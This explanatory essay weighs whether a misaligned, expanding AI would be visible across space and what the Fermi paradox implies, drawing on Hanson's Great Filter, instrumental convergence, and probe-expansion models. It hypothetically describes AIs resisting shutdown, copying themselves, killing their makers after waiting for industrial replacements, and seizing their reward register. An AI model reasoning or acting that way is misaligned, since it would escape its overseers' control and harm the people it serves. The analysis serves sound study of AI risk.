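# Would a misaligned, expanding AI be visible across space, and what does the silence of the cosmos tell us?

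## What does a silent sky have to do with misaligned AI?

The Great Silence is the absence of any confirmed sign of technology beyond Earth. Astronomers began searching in 1960, mostly for artificial radio signals and less often for optical and infrared emissions. Grimaldi (2026) counts more than 200 searches since then in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, with no confirmed detection. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that a comet from outside the solar system had shown no trace of technology. In late September, Starr (2026) wrote in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* that nobody had still found concrete signs of alien life of any kind.

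A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Some misaligned AIs might also be expansionist, meaning that they keep acquiring matter and energy beyond their home planet, whatever their final goal. People fear building such a machine on Earth. If technological species tend to build them, some species elsewhere should have done so long ago, and the results might be visible from here, which is why the silence is relevant to AI. This reasoning grew out of an older argument about why no aliens have visited Earth.

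### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of extraterrestrials over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. He was eating with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, whose recollections Jones later collected in *Where Is Everybody?* The conversation on the walk to lunch had been about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon of little green men stealing the city's trash cans. The cartoon was published on 20 May 1950, which helps to date the lunch. At the table, Fermi suddenly asked, in Konopinski's version, "but where is everybody?" Teller recalled that everyone laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

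York remembered more, though he said he was hazy about the end of the conversation. In his account, Fermi estimated how likely it was that earthlike planets existed, that they had life, that this life produced something like humans, and that high technology lasted. Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He suggested they might not have come because interstellar flight was impossible or never seemed worth the effort, or because technological civilizations did not last long enough to manage it.

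Fermi did ask a question, but how it came to be called the "Fermi paradox" is less clear, according to *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018). Much of the later debate goes back to Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that a migration between the stars would fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age. Since no extraterrestrials are here, Hart concluded that there are none. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced the migrants with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on.

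The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light crosses it in a million years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that this is enough time for 4,500 crossings. They agree with Hart that there has been ample time and that a single civilization sending out such probes would have been enough. But they do not accept his conclusion, because people have barely begun to search the solar system for probes or traces of past visits.

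Fermi's question is harder to dismiss if machines can do the expanding. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, points out that a civilization with autonomous industry in space can spread without crewed starships, life support or settlers. Expansion by machine can also tolerate long waits and many failures. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, replaces Fermi's question with the question of why we see no machines and AIs colonizing the Galaxy.

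### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treated the silence as evidence about humanity's future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's current stage, and a "colonization explosion". None of the billion trillion or so stars in the observable universe appears to have produced anything that reached the last step. The Great Filter is whatever makes completing all nine steps so unlikely. It may be one nearly impossible step or several hard ones.

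Specialists have a plausible story for each step. Biologists can explain how cells arose and grew complex without any great stroke of luck, and technological optimists can explain how our descendants will reach the stars. Together, these stories imply that we should see other civilizations. We don't, so at least one of the stories must be wrong. If the improbable step is behind us, say at the origin of life, the silence doesn't imply that we are in danger. If it lies between our stage and the spread through space, nearly everyone who gets this far fails, and we should expect to fail too. This is why Hanson thought that discovering independent life on Mars, or a radio signal from another species, would be bad news. Either would suggest that the early steps are easy, which makes it more likely that the improbable step is still ahead of us.

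Earth's history helps less in placing the filter than one might expect. Hanson imagines a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks should take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar almost always runs out of time. But in the rare successes, the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks both take about 0.24 hours, because the burglar would have failed if either had taken much longer. A species looking back at its own past is like the successful burglar, and can learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took. However, Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged this "hard steps" view of evolution in 2025.

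Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, because we understand those least. He counted roughly nine hard steps in biology and added two more: getting the right kind of planet and surviving the present stage. If the chance of passing each of the eleven steps is one in a hundred, the chance of passing them all is one in 10²², low enough to explain silence among some 10²¹ stars. Even this fairly hopeful estimate gives humanity only about a one in a hundred chance of surviving the present stage.

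### Why a misaligned AI would still be there afterwards

Hanson named nuclear war and ecological collapse among the disasters that might lie ahead. Either could silence a planet for good, as could a plague. A war ends when nobody is left to fight it, and a plague ends when it runs out of hosts, so an observer near another star would see activity on the planet stop.

A misaligned AI that destroys its makers is different because the AI survives. To keep running without people, it would have to generate its own power, repair itself and make parts. With those abilities, it could also build more of itself and eventually leave the planet. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis therefore counts such a machine as "expanding lasting life", which the filter is supposed to prevent. The essay starts from an aside by Hanson about what might be stopping civilizations: "this disaster can't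 be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

Dougan expects machines never to become conscious, and so to remain tools that stop operating once their users are gone. But consciousness seems to be the wrong test, because the argument only needs a machine that keeps pursuing a goal competently, whether or not it feels anything. A better reason to doubt that the machine would carry on is that an AI might be able to kill its makers well before it could replace their power stations and chip factories. It would then break down soon after they died, and from a distance its planet would look like one that had suffered a plague. The contrast with other disasters therefore holds only for AIs that can keep an industry going.

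In 2024, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that AI itself is the Great Filter. The usual objection appears in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), which grants that AI might cut biological civilizations short but argues that the activities of the machines that replaced them should be apparent as well.

### What there would be to see

A technosignature is an effect of technology that could be detected from a distance. Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007 to give a scattered set of searches one name, and it covers much more than messages. An AI that never tried to communicate would still produce technosignatures if it rebuilt its surroundings on a large enough scale.

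The usual measure of scale is energy. In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the power they use. A Type II civilization uses the full power of a star, about 10²⁶ watts. A Type III civilization uses the power of a galaxy, about 10³⁶ watts, or ten billion suns. Below them, at about 10¹⁶ watts, comes Type I, which works on the scale of a planet. Vidal and colleagues turn the classes into a continuous index,

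K = 2 + (1/10) log₁₀(P / L☉),

where P is the power a civilization uses and L☉ is the power output of the Sun. Each whole step in K is a factor of ten billion. Humanity used about 19.6 terawatts in 2021, which gives K ≈ 0.67, and it would have to use some twenty trillion times as much to reach Type II. The index takes no account of who uses the power, so it applies to an AI as well as to a living species.

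The best-known way to reach Type II is a Dyson swarm, many separate collectors around a star that together capture much of its light. Freeman Dyson published the idea in 1960. The collectors would dim the star and should radiate in the infrared, as Grimaldi notes of Dyson's structures in general. Hanson thought colonists might turn a star's asteroids into collectors, and more advanced ones might enclose stars or take them apart within a million years of arriving. Nobody has done any of this to our asteroid belt, Jupiter or the Sun. As far as anyone can tell, the nearby stars and galaxies behave like dead matter obeying simple physics.

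### The argument in five premises

The argument about misaligned AI runs as follows.

1. Other technological species arose within reach of us.
2. Some of them built misaligned AI.
3. Some of those AIs expanded beyond their home planets.
4. Expansion leaves traces that we could detect.
5. We detect none.

So at least one of the first four premises is false, or describes something much rarer than people suppose.

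Whether a species is "within reach" depends on time as well as distance. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, so a swarm built there a million years ago would still be invisible from Earth. A species counts only if it arose close enough and early enough for its machines, or their light, to have reached us. The number of such species is a question for biology and astronomy, and it could be zero.

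Premise 2 concerns whether other species would lose control of their AI. Any species might find it hard to give a machine the goals they want, or the difficulty might come from the particular way humans build AI. We have no other species' AI to compare with ours. Premise 3 depends on whether an AI with some arbitrary goal would want the resources of other stars and could get to them. Premise 4 depends on physics, including what signs an expanding AI could not avoid giving off, whether it could hide (Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet), and whether its light would reach us long enough before the AI did for anyone to notice.

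The strength of premise 5 depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. Grimaldi stresses that searches have covered only a minute fraction of the possible signals, so finding nothing limits how common detectable technology can be but cannot show that there is no technology at all. This caution applies most to faint or brief signals, which a telescope catches only if it is pointed the right way at the right moment. A galaxy with most of its starlight intercepted would be much harder to miss. However, if an expanding AI prevents observers like us from existing wherever it goes, anyone still around to look will tend to find an empty sky, however common such AIs are elsewhere.

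None of the premises has to be entirely false, because the argument depends on quantities. The expected number of detections is the number of technological species within reach, multiplied by the share that build misaligned AI, the share of those whose AI expands, and the share of those whose AI leaves traces that our searches would have caught. If this expected number is λ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing nothing is e^(−λ), which is 37% for λ = 1 and 5% for λ = 3. Silence therefore suggests that λ is not much above one. If there were a million species and each share were one in ten, we should expect a thousand detections, and silence would be astonishing. It would be unsurprising if each share were one in a hundred, because we should then expect only one detection. The silence limits only the product, so we can't infer from it which of the four numbers is small.

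Living engineers might build a Dyson swarm, as might an AI that served them faithfully or one that had killed them. The swarm would look the same through a telescope in each case, so finding one would not by itself reveal a misaligned AI. Kipping makes the same point with a mathematical model of a generic "infection" that spreads from galaxy to galaxy, in which it does not matter what is spreading. The absence of swarms likewise counts against every kind of expander at once. Misaligned AIs that expand visibly cannot be more common than visible expanders of all kinds, so a limit on the total is also a limit on them. But the total could be small merely because technological species are rare, and in that case we could not infer from the silence how often such a species loses control of the AI it builds.

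## Would a misaligned AI expand beyond its home planet?

An AI could pursue goals its makers never intended and still never leave its home planet. Premise 3, that some misaligned AIs expand, therefore needs its own argument. The usual argument is that more matter and energy would probably help an AI achieve its ultimate goal, whatever that goal is.

### Why a chess robot might want the Galaxy

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It cannot play once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More hardware would let it play more and better chess, so it also has a reason to copy itself onto other computers and take what resources it can. None of this requires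 a survival instinct or hostility to people. Space, time, matter and usable energy would also help with almost any other goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things are useful for nearly all of them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If both are right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to have a goal that requires few resources. Even an AI with the goal of calculating the digits of pi could use a second planet's worth of computers, and then a second star's worth of power.

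Expanding might also take few resources. Once an AI has one working self-replicating probe, that probe's copies can continue the expansion. Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit would gather in several hours. Building such a probe is harder than supplying this energy. Nobody has yet built a machine that can land on an asteroid and make a copy of itself, and the argument assumes that an AI eventually could.

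### Small goals can lead outward too

Bostrom points out that an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources after making them. It could check that all 32 met the specification, then check again in case the first check was faulty. If success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0, and it is already within ε of certain that it has succeeded, it can gain at most ε from further effort. That gain may be only one in a trillion, but it is still worth having if the effort has no downside the AI cares about. The argument is fragile because any downside larger than ε would stop the AI, even a slight built-in dislike of using energy.

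Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, that an AI with many goals needs only one that is never fully met to have a use for the rest of the universe. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares such an AI to a person with two kinds of desire. Divers will fight for air if their equipment fails, but they don't stockpile oxygen at home. The desire to make the world better has no such limit, so a person with both desires is never completely satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could have a use for the rest of the universe, because it could keep checking the color and fortifying the car against anyone who might repaint it, including aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

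*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* discusses a book that ends with an AI spreading through the universe, and suggests that the AI might meet other species after hundreds of millions of years. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* imagines the AI's probes harvesting every star they can reach until they meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own, who might want to buy a record of humanity. If the nearest such aliens are so far away that reaching them would take hundreds of millions of years, we should expect a quiet sky in our own neighborhood.

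### How much would an AI want?

Philosophers have recently criticized instrumental convergence, mainly because of its role in arguments that AI could destroy humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents achieve many goals but denies that they will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that AIs will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim.

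This criticism applies less well to space. Mining an uninhabited asteroid, unlike robbing a bank, has no victims, so an AI wouldn't need to be unusually ruthless to do it. Thorstad's argument is a better reason to doubt that an AI would turn on its makers than to doubt that it would expand to other planets once it had. The argument leaves open whether the AI would have any use for those planets.

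Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Thorstad gives their definition of the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Now compare two states, where the futures open from the first include a copy of those open from the second. Turner and colleagues proved that if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give the first state more power as give the second more. A switched-off agent has only one future, so relatively few shuffles favor being switched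 off. By the same reasoning, an AI with a fleet of probes would seem to have more futures open to it than an AI confined to a planet.

Thorstad's counterexample is "Dreamland", a large region that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem favors going there. One could object that a sensible agent would regard those states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The example also works against expansion, because a computer on the home planet could run a virtual world with an enormous number of states, and the theorem might then favor staying on the planet.

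Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis on an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should give no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. This undermines the claim that nearly all AIs would do so. But the argument from silence could hold even if the odds were far lower. If a thousand misaligned AIs had arisen and only 1% expanded, there would still be ten expanding AIs.

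In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not predict much, since we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that has eliminated its makers and has no rivals on its planet comes close to that description, so the claim is more predictive for the AIs that matter here.

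### Reasons to stay at home

An AI might have a goal that one planet can satisfy. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Others might have limited projects, and an article on Centauri Dreams argues that even large physics experiments and fast interstellar travel may not require a significant fraction of a star's output. That is reasonable for an AI with a finite list of projects, but not for one with an endless task, such as calculating the digits of pi. According to Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the physicist Frank Wilczek has suggested that the most advanced machine intelligence would work best in cold, dark places and might want to be left alone. Such a machine would have left its planet, but it would have little reason to surround a star with collectors.

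Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a contented AI would stay contented. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they argue that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working AI to do its job. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* also predicts that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a superficial habit, which would disappear as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. Nobody has experiments on superintelligent machines to support this. The argument about building a second AI also seems incomplete, because an AI built to do a small job still has only a small job to do. The danger is that a lazy AI might be careless about the goals it gives the second one.

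**Impatience** could keep an AI at home even if its goal were unlimited. Bostrom notes that an AI which discounts the future exponentially would never reach a date after which expansion stopped being worthwhile, because it would discount the resources used in a later launch by the same factor as the benefits. But the AI would still have to wait for the benefits after each launch. Ivliev's probe needs roughly 10¹⁵ joules to travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A star like the Sun produces about 10³⁴ joules a year, or 10¹⁹ times as much. If the AI had to wait a century for that energy, it would decline to launch only if it valued each year about a third less than the year before. If it had to wait a thousand years, a discount of a little over 4% a year would be enough, and many human investors discount at least that steeply. So fairly ordinary impatience could prevent interstellar travel.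 It would do much less to stop the AI from exploiting its own star, where the returns would come sooner.

**Seizing the reward signal** might also keep an AI at home. Omohundro's chess robot might count its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. People compare this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centers and refused food. But an AI with this goal might still expand, because a register of n bits can hold numbers only up to 2ⁿ − 1, and a larger number would require more memory and therefore more matter. If the register had a fixed size, the AI would fill it at once and might then defend it, as the other AI defended its red car. It would stay at home only if it did not care about the register's future, or if it were as heedless as the rats.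 Omohundro adds that the problem does not arise if the goal refers to what happens in the world instead of to the register.

The forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016) considers AIs with **unstable goals**. An AI's goal might contradict itself, or change whenever the AI examined it. It might also depend on a mistaken picture of the world, as it would if someone in the eighteenth century had told a machine to maximize phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Most such AIs would crash or do little. But developers trying to make them stable might produce one that could gain great power while still unstable, and it might then destroy both its makers and itself.

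Omohundro expects self-improving systems to repair such faults. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste fuel driving in circles, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Raiden's AI might not last long enough to make this repair. Raiden also observes that people gain power through general reasoning despite serious flaws, which shows that a mind can be powerful without being coherent. However, the same example also suggests that an incoherent mind can survive for a long time.

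**Failing industry** would stop an AI that killed its makers too early. Ivliev lists what an AI would need to spread through space: long-range planning, autonomous robots, local materials, factories for at least some critical parts, computers that run for centuries, and a way to launch probes to other stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having all of this. Companies are already working on parts of it. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would serve as an orbital data center, and in the longer term it plans to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon. An AI that planned ahead would notice that it still depended on people and would tolerate them until it had replacements. This explanation works best for AIs that kill by accident or fail to think ahead.

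**Fear of its own copies** might restrain an AI that had every other reason to expand. Bostrom lists the risk to an AI's internal stability as a possible reason not to develop a technology. Probes at distant stars would have to act for years without instructions, and if their goals drifted, the AI would have created its own rivals. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly thought living civilizations might avoid self-replicating probes as too dangerous. Ivliev replies that an AI could limit how often its probes copied themselves, or send probes that could not copy themselves. It could also build a swarm around its own star, close enough to supervise.

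### Machines that never evolved

The astronomers Mario Livio and Martin Rees think we expect expansion because we are used to creatures shaped by natural selection. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that chemistry limits organic brains and that machines may overtake them within a century or two. Electronic intelligence might last for billions of years. Because natural selection would not have produced these machines, they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

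Machines have no evolutionary past, which is a good reason not to assume that they would inherit our ambitions. But the chess robot has no such past, and it still seeks resources because they are useful for playing chess. Natural selection could also act on machines once they started copying themselves. Copies separated by light-years could not communicate quickly, and any varieties that spread faster would come to outnumber the others. Careful error-checking might delay this for a very long time.

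Livio and Rees are also writing about thinking machines in general. It would be odd for a misaligned AI to destroy its makers on purpose and then turn to contemplation, although one that destroyed them by accident might. The machines Livio and Rees describe also leave their planets to live in deep space, where weightlessness makes it easier to build massive structures, and the essay recommends looking for Dyson spheres.

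### One exception could be enough

Each of these explanations might be true of many AIs, but if there have been many, it has to be true of nearly all of them to account for the silence. Suppose N misaligned AIs have arisen within reach of us, and each independently has a probability p of expanding. The chance that none of them expands is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is approximately the earlier e^(−λ) with λ = pN. With ten AIs, this chance is still 5% if p is 26%, so an explanation that held for about three in four AIs would be tolerable. With 100,000 AIs, p would have to be about 0.003% to give the same 5% chance, so the explanation could fail for only about three of them on average. People who write about the Fermi paradox use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the silence by a choice that every civilization would have to make in the same way.

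Ivliev uses this objection against Sergey Popov, who proposed in 2026 that civilizations would leave major decisions to AI and that rational AI would see no point in expanding across the Galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the AI's goal. An AI would have reason to put backups at other stars whenever pV > c, where p is now the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy it at home, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. Not every AI has to meet this condition, but if c is tiny, it would be surprising if none did.

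Even so, one exception might not fill the Galaxy. Geoffrey Landis proposed that expansion may stop in patches and leave large regions empty if probes or settlers can travel only a limited distance and some of the places they reach never send out more. This is more plausible for settlers, who may lose interest in expanding, than for copies of a single AI with a single goal.

A better reply is that the AIs may not be independent. Species on different planets would have different cultures, but the same physics and mathematics would apply to all their machines. Suppose there is a probability q that some technical obstacle stops every AI from expanding. The chance of silence is then

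q + (1 − q)e^(−pN),

which never falls below q, however many AIs there are. If q is 1%, the silence has at least a 1% chance. Without such an obstacle, the chance that 100,000 AIs would all stay at home when each had a one in a thousand chance of expanding is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

That makes a shared obstacle look like a much better explanation than 100,000 separate decisions, but another possible explanation is that there were never many AIs. Suppose we initially give a 30% chance to there being almost no AIs, 1% to there being many and an obstacle that stops them all, and 69% to there being many and no obstacle. The silence practically rules out the last possibility, which leaves the obstacle with about a 3% chance. We would need technical evidence of such an obstacle to believe in it more strongly.

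Only some of these explanations could apply everywhere. If goals can vary as freely as Bostrom thinks, there is no reason for every AI to be contented or impatient. Whether industry fails could also vary, because it depends on whether a species develops robots before or after dangerous AI. Unstable goals are a better candidate for a universal explanation, because a proof that no self-improving machine can keep its goals stable would apply to every such AI. Every AI would also face the delay in sending instructions to distant copies, but that delay might prevent only uncontrolled copying, and a single AI that trusted its error-checking would be an exception.

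### Could a failing AI release simple replicators?

A shared obstacle would have to stop whatever the AI left behind as well as the AI itself. A commenter called turchin argued in reply to Raiden's post that an unstable AI might release simple self-replicating probes before it broke down. These probes could not evolve and would have no complicated goals to go wrong. If many AIs had broken down, turchin argued, at least one would surely have released such probes first.

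Raiden gave three answers. Most AIs would not need simple probes, because they would lead the expansion themselves. An AI that became less stable with every modification would probably acquire the means to destroy itself before it could build a probe. Any probe capable of colonizing the universe might have to be intelligent enough to break down like the AI that built it.

The second answer is the strongest, since bombs and plagues seem much easier to make than a factory that can build copies of itself from asteroid material. The third is weaker because bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without intelligence, although they don't need to make computer chips.

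turchin was not convinced that all of 100,000 AIs would fail in time. Some of their makers might survive and settle space without AI. Or an AI might leave behind tiny self-replicating machines that could not travel between stars on purpose but drifted from comet to comet, filling the Galaxy in about a billion years. That would take an average speed of about 30 kilometers per second, roughly the speed at which Earth orbits the Sun, though the machines would also have to survive very long periods of radiation and cold. Raiden replied that an explanation does not have to cover every case, as long as it makes the silence reasonably likely, and said it would not be too surprising if none of the 100,000 had managed to release working probes.

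turchin compared the drifting machines to mechanical plants and suggested searching space for what remained of them. If they needed as little energy as that comparison implies, they could have spread through a whole galaxy without blocking enough starlight for us to notice.

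## How fast could it spread between stars and galaxies?

Machines drifting from comet to comet might take a billion years to fill the Galaxy. Self-replicating probes with engines could do it in a few million, and some might cross to other galaxies. Speed matters to premise 1 because the faster an AI travels, the farther away it could have started and still have reached us by now.

### From one star to the next

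A self-replicating probe would repeat the same cycle at every star. A rocket or a fixed launcher brings it up to speed, and it coasts for decades or centuries. It has to brake near the target star before landing on an asteroid or a small moon, where it sets up a power supply and begins to mine. It uses the ore to make tools and then a factory, which builds and fuels copies of the probe. The copies then leave for stars that no probe has reached.

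Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-replicating probe, REPRO, in 1980. Centauri Dreams' *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005) describes it as a huge ship with fusion engines that burn helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere. Each probe would set up an automated factory that built a new probe every 500 years.

Suppose such probes travel 10 light-years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light and spend 500 years rebuilding at each stop. Each flight takes 100 years, so each hop takes 600 years in total. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 hops, or about 6 million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years. Most of the crossing time is spent rebuilding, so doubling the probes' speed would save only half a million years, while halving the rebuilding time would save 2.5 million.

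If probes can copy themselves, making enough of them takes relatively little time. If every occupied star sends out one successful probe per 600-year cycle, the number of occupied stars can double each cycle until nearby targets run out. About 37 doublings, taking 22,000 years, would be enough for 100 billion stars. Probes that can't copy themselves are much slower unless their makers build a great many. In the simulations in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), eight such probes needed about 3 billion years to explore a quarter of the Galaxy.

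### Hart, Tipler and the danger of copying

Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) considered settlement by living beings. According to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart's wave of settlement would cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years if ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light without stopping. Pauses to establish colonies would raise this to about two million years.

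Tipler's argument was about AI from the start. In a 1980 passage quoted in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, he assumed a self-replicating machine "with intelligence comparable to the human level". He thought such a machine could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the time. Faster probes would reduce this to about 4 million years. According to *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Tipler also saw that the program might "go into business for itself" and escape its makers' control, which would essentially make it a misaligned AI.

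In a 1983 reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman worried about such probes because their numbers could grow exponentially. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that the descendants of a single probe could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies within 2 million years.

This may be a good reason for a biological species not to build probes, but it explains little about misaligned AI. The species could still lose control of an AI, which would then decide for itself whether to build them. The AI might also fear losing control of its copies, but if it built them anyway and did lose control, the result would be a Galaxy full of runaway machines, which should be easier to notice than a controlled expansion.

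Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, thinks the danger from copying errors is small. Filling the Galaxy takes roughly 10¹¹ copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumor. Engineers could also make a probe check its program and shut down if it found an error. The comparison with cells is generous, since nobody knows how reliably a machine could copy an entire factory, but it does show that getting 10¹¹ copies right is not an absurd goal.

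Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes might prey on the others and halt the expansion. Wiley answers that the prey would be fleeing outward at top speed, and that the predators would have to stop and rebuild as often as the prey. The predators could cut off the region beyond them but could not catch probes on the far side of the Galaxy. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Forgan, which found that predators would not generally reduce the number of probes by much.

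### Brakes that work better on settlers than on machines

Newman and Sagan argued in 1981 that filling the Galaxy could take about as long as the Galaxy has existed. They assumed that people leave for another star only when their planet is full, and that long-lived civilizations have low population growth. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, object that overcrowding doesn't explain most human migration, and that starships would do little to relieve it. The overcrowding assumption fits machines even less well, because a factory with fuel and spare parts can launch a probe whether or not its asteroid is crowded.

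Energy requirements also limit settlers more than probes. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,900 zettajoules, or about 7 × 10²⁴ joules, for a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light. That is six years' output for an imagined economy of 900 billion people spread across the solar system. It is also more than a billion times the energy of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light.

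Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, explained patchy expansion by cultural differences, which arise because messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. A colony founds more colonies with probability P; otherwise it never does. If P is below a critical value, colonies that don't expand eventually surround those that do. If P is well above that value, expansion continues and leaves only small gaps. Near the critical value, the empty regions can be arbitrarily large.

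Landis set P, the chance that a colony goes on to expand, at one third and gave each colony about five neighbors within range. One of these is the colony it came from, so on average it can found at most 1.3 colonies that expand in turn, and fewer when several compete for the same star. That is close to the borderline between expansion that dies out and expansion that continues, which is why Earth could lie in a large gap. For copies of a single AI, P should be close to 1 unless they break down. Even among settlers, the gaps may not last. When Wiley let colonies sometimes die or change their minds, holes opened in the barrier of colonies that had stopped expanding, and the expansion eventually reached everywhere. In another simulation, described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), the largest gap inside the settled region was about 30 light-years across.

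Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran simulations in which the stars move. They also allowed for the possibility that only a fraction f of star systems are any use to settlers. They call this the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a formally habitable world turns out to be no place to settle. How easily an expansion gets from star to star depends on

η = fρd³,

where ρ is the density of stars and d is the range of the ships. Above η ≈ 0.88, nearly all the usable systems form one connected network. There are about 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun. Settlers who could use 3% of systems would therefore need a range of about 23 light-years, while machines that could use any system would need only about 7. Kipping likewise thinks the Aurora effect is probably weaker for machines, which can use bare rock.

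Ships with too short a range to reach the next star could still spread eventually, because stars drift past one another. The fastest stars, moving at about 100 kilometers per second, would carry settled systems across the Galaxy in 300 million years.

Crossing the Galaxy is not the same as keeping it, however. Suppose a settlement lasts for an average time Tₛ and takes a time Tₗ to found another. The share of usable systems that are settled then levels off at

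X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ,

or at zero if settlements die before they can reproduce. With 3% of systems usable and settlements lasting a million years, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found about a 10% chance that nobody would have visited Earth in the past million years. In a run with shorter-lived settlements, a few clusters kept resettling their own dead worlds, and the chance for a system outside them was about 89%.

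Death is the only limit here that could hold back machines as much as people. If a factory needs 500 years to produce a successful probe and lasts a million, X is 99.95%. If it usually breaks down within 500 years, the expansion dies out. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) discusses recent claims that self-copying probes must fail after a certain number of generations. Such a limit would stop an expansion that needed 10,000 hops, but would be much less of a problem for one that took longer flights and needed only three.

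These models were also built to answer Hart's question of why nobody is here. An empty patch around the Sun would answer it, but the rest of the Galaxy would not look empty. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that if settlers had filled much of the Milky Way but missed or avoided us, many other stars should have technology that we might be able to detect.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask in *Eternity in six hours* whether a civilization could launch probes directly to other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. Their design has three parts: a tiny machine that can copy itself, a rocket to stop it at its destination, and a launcher powered by the Sun.

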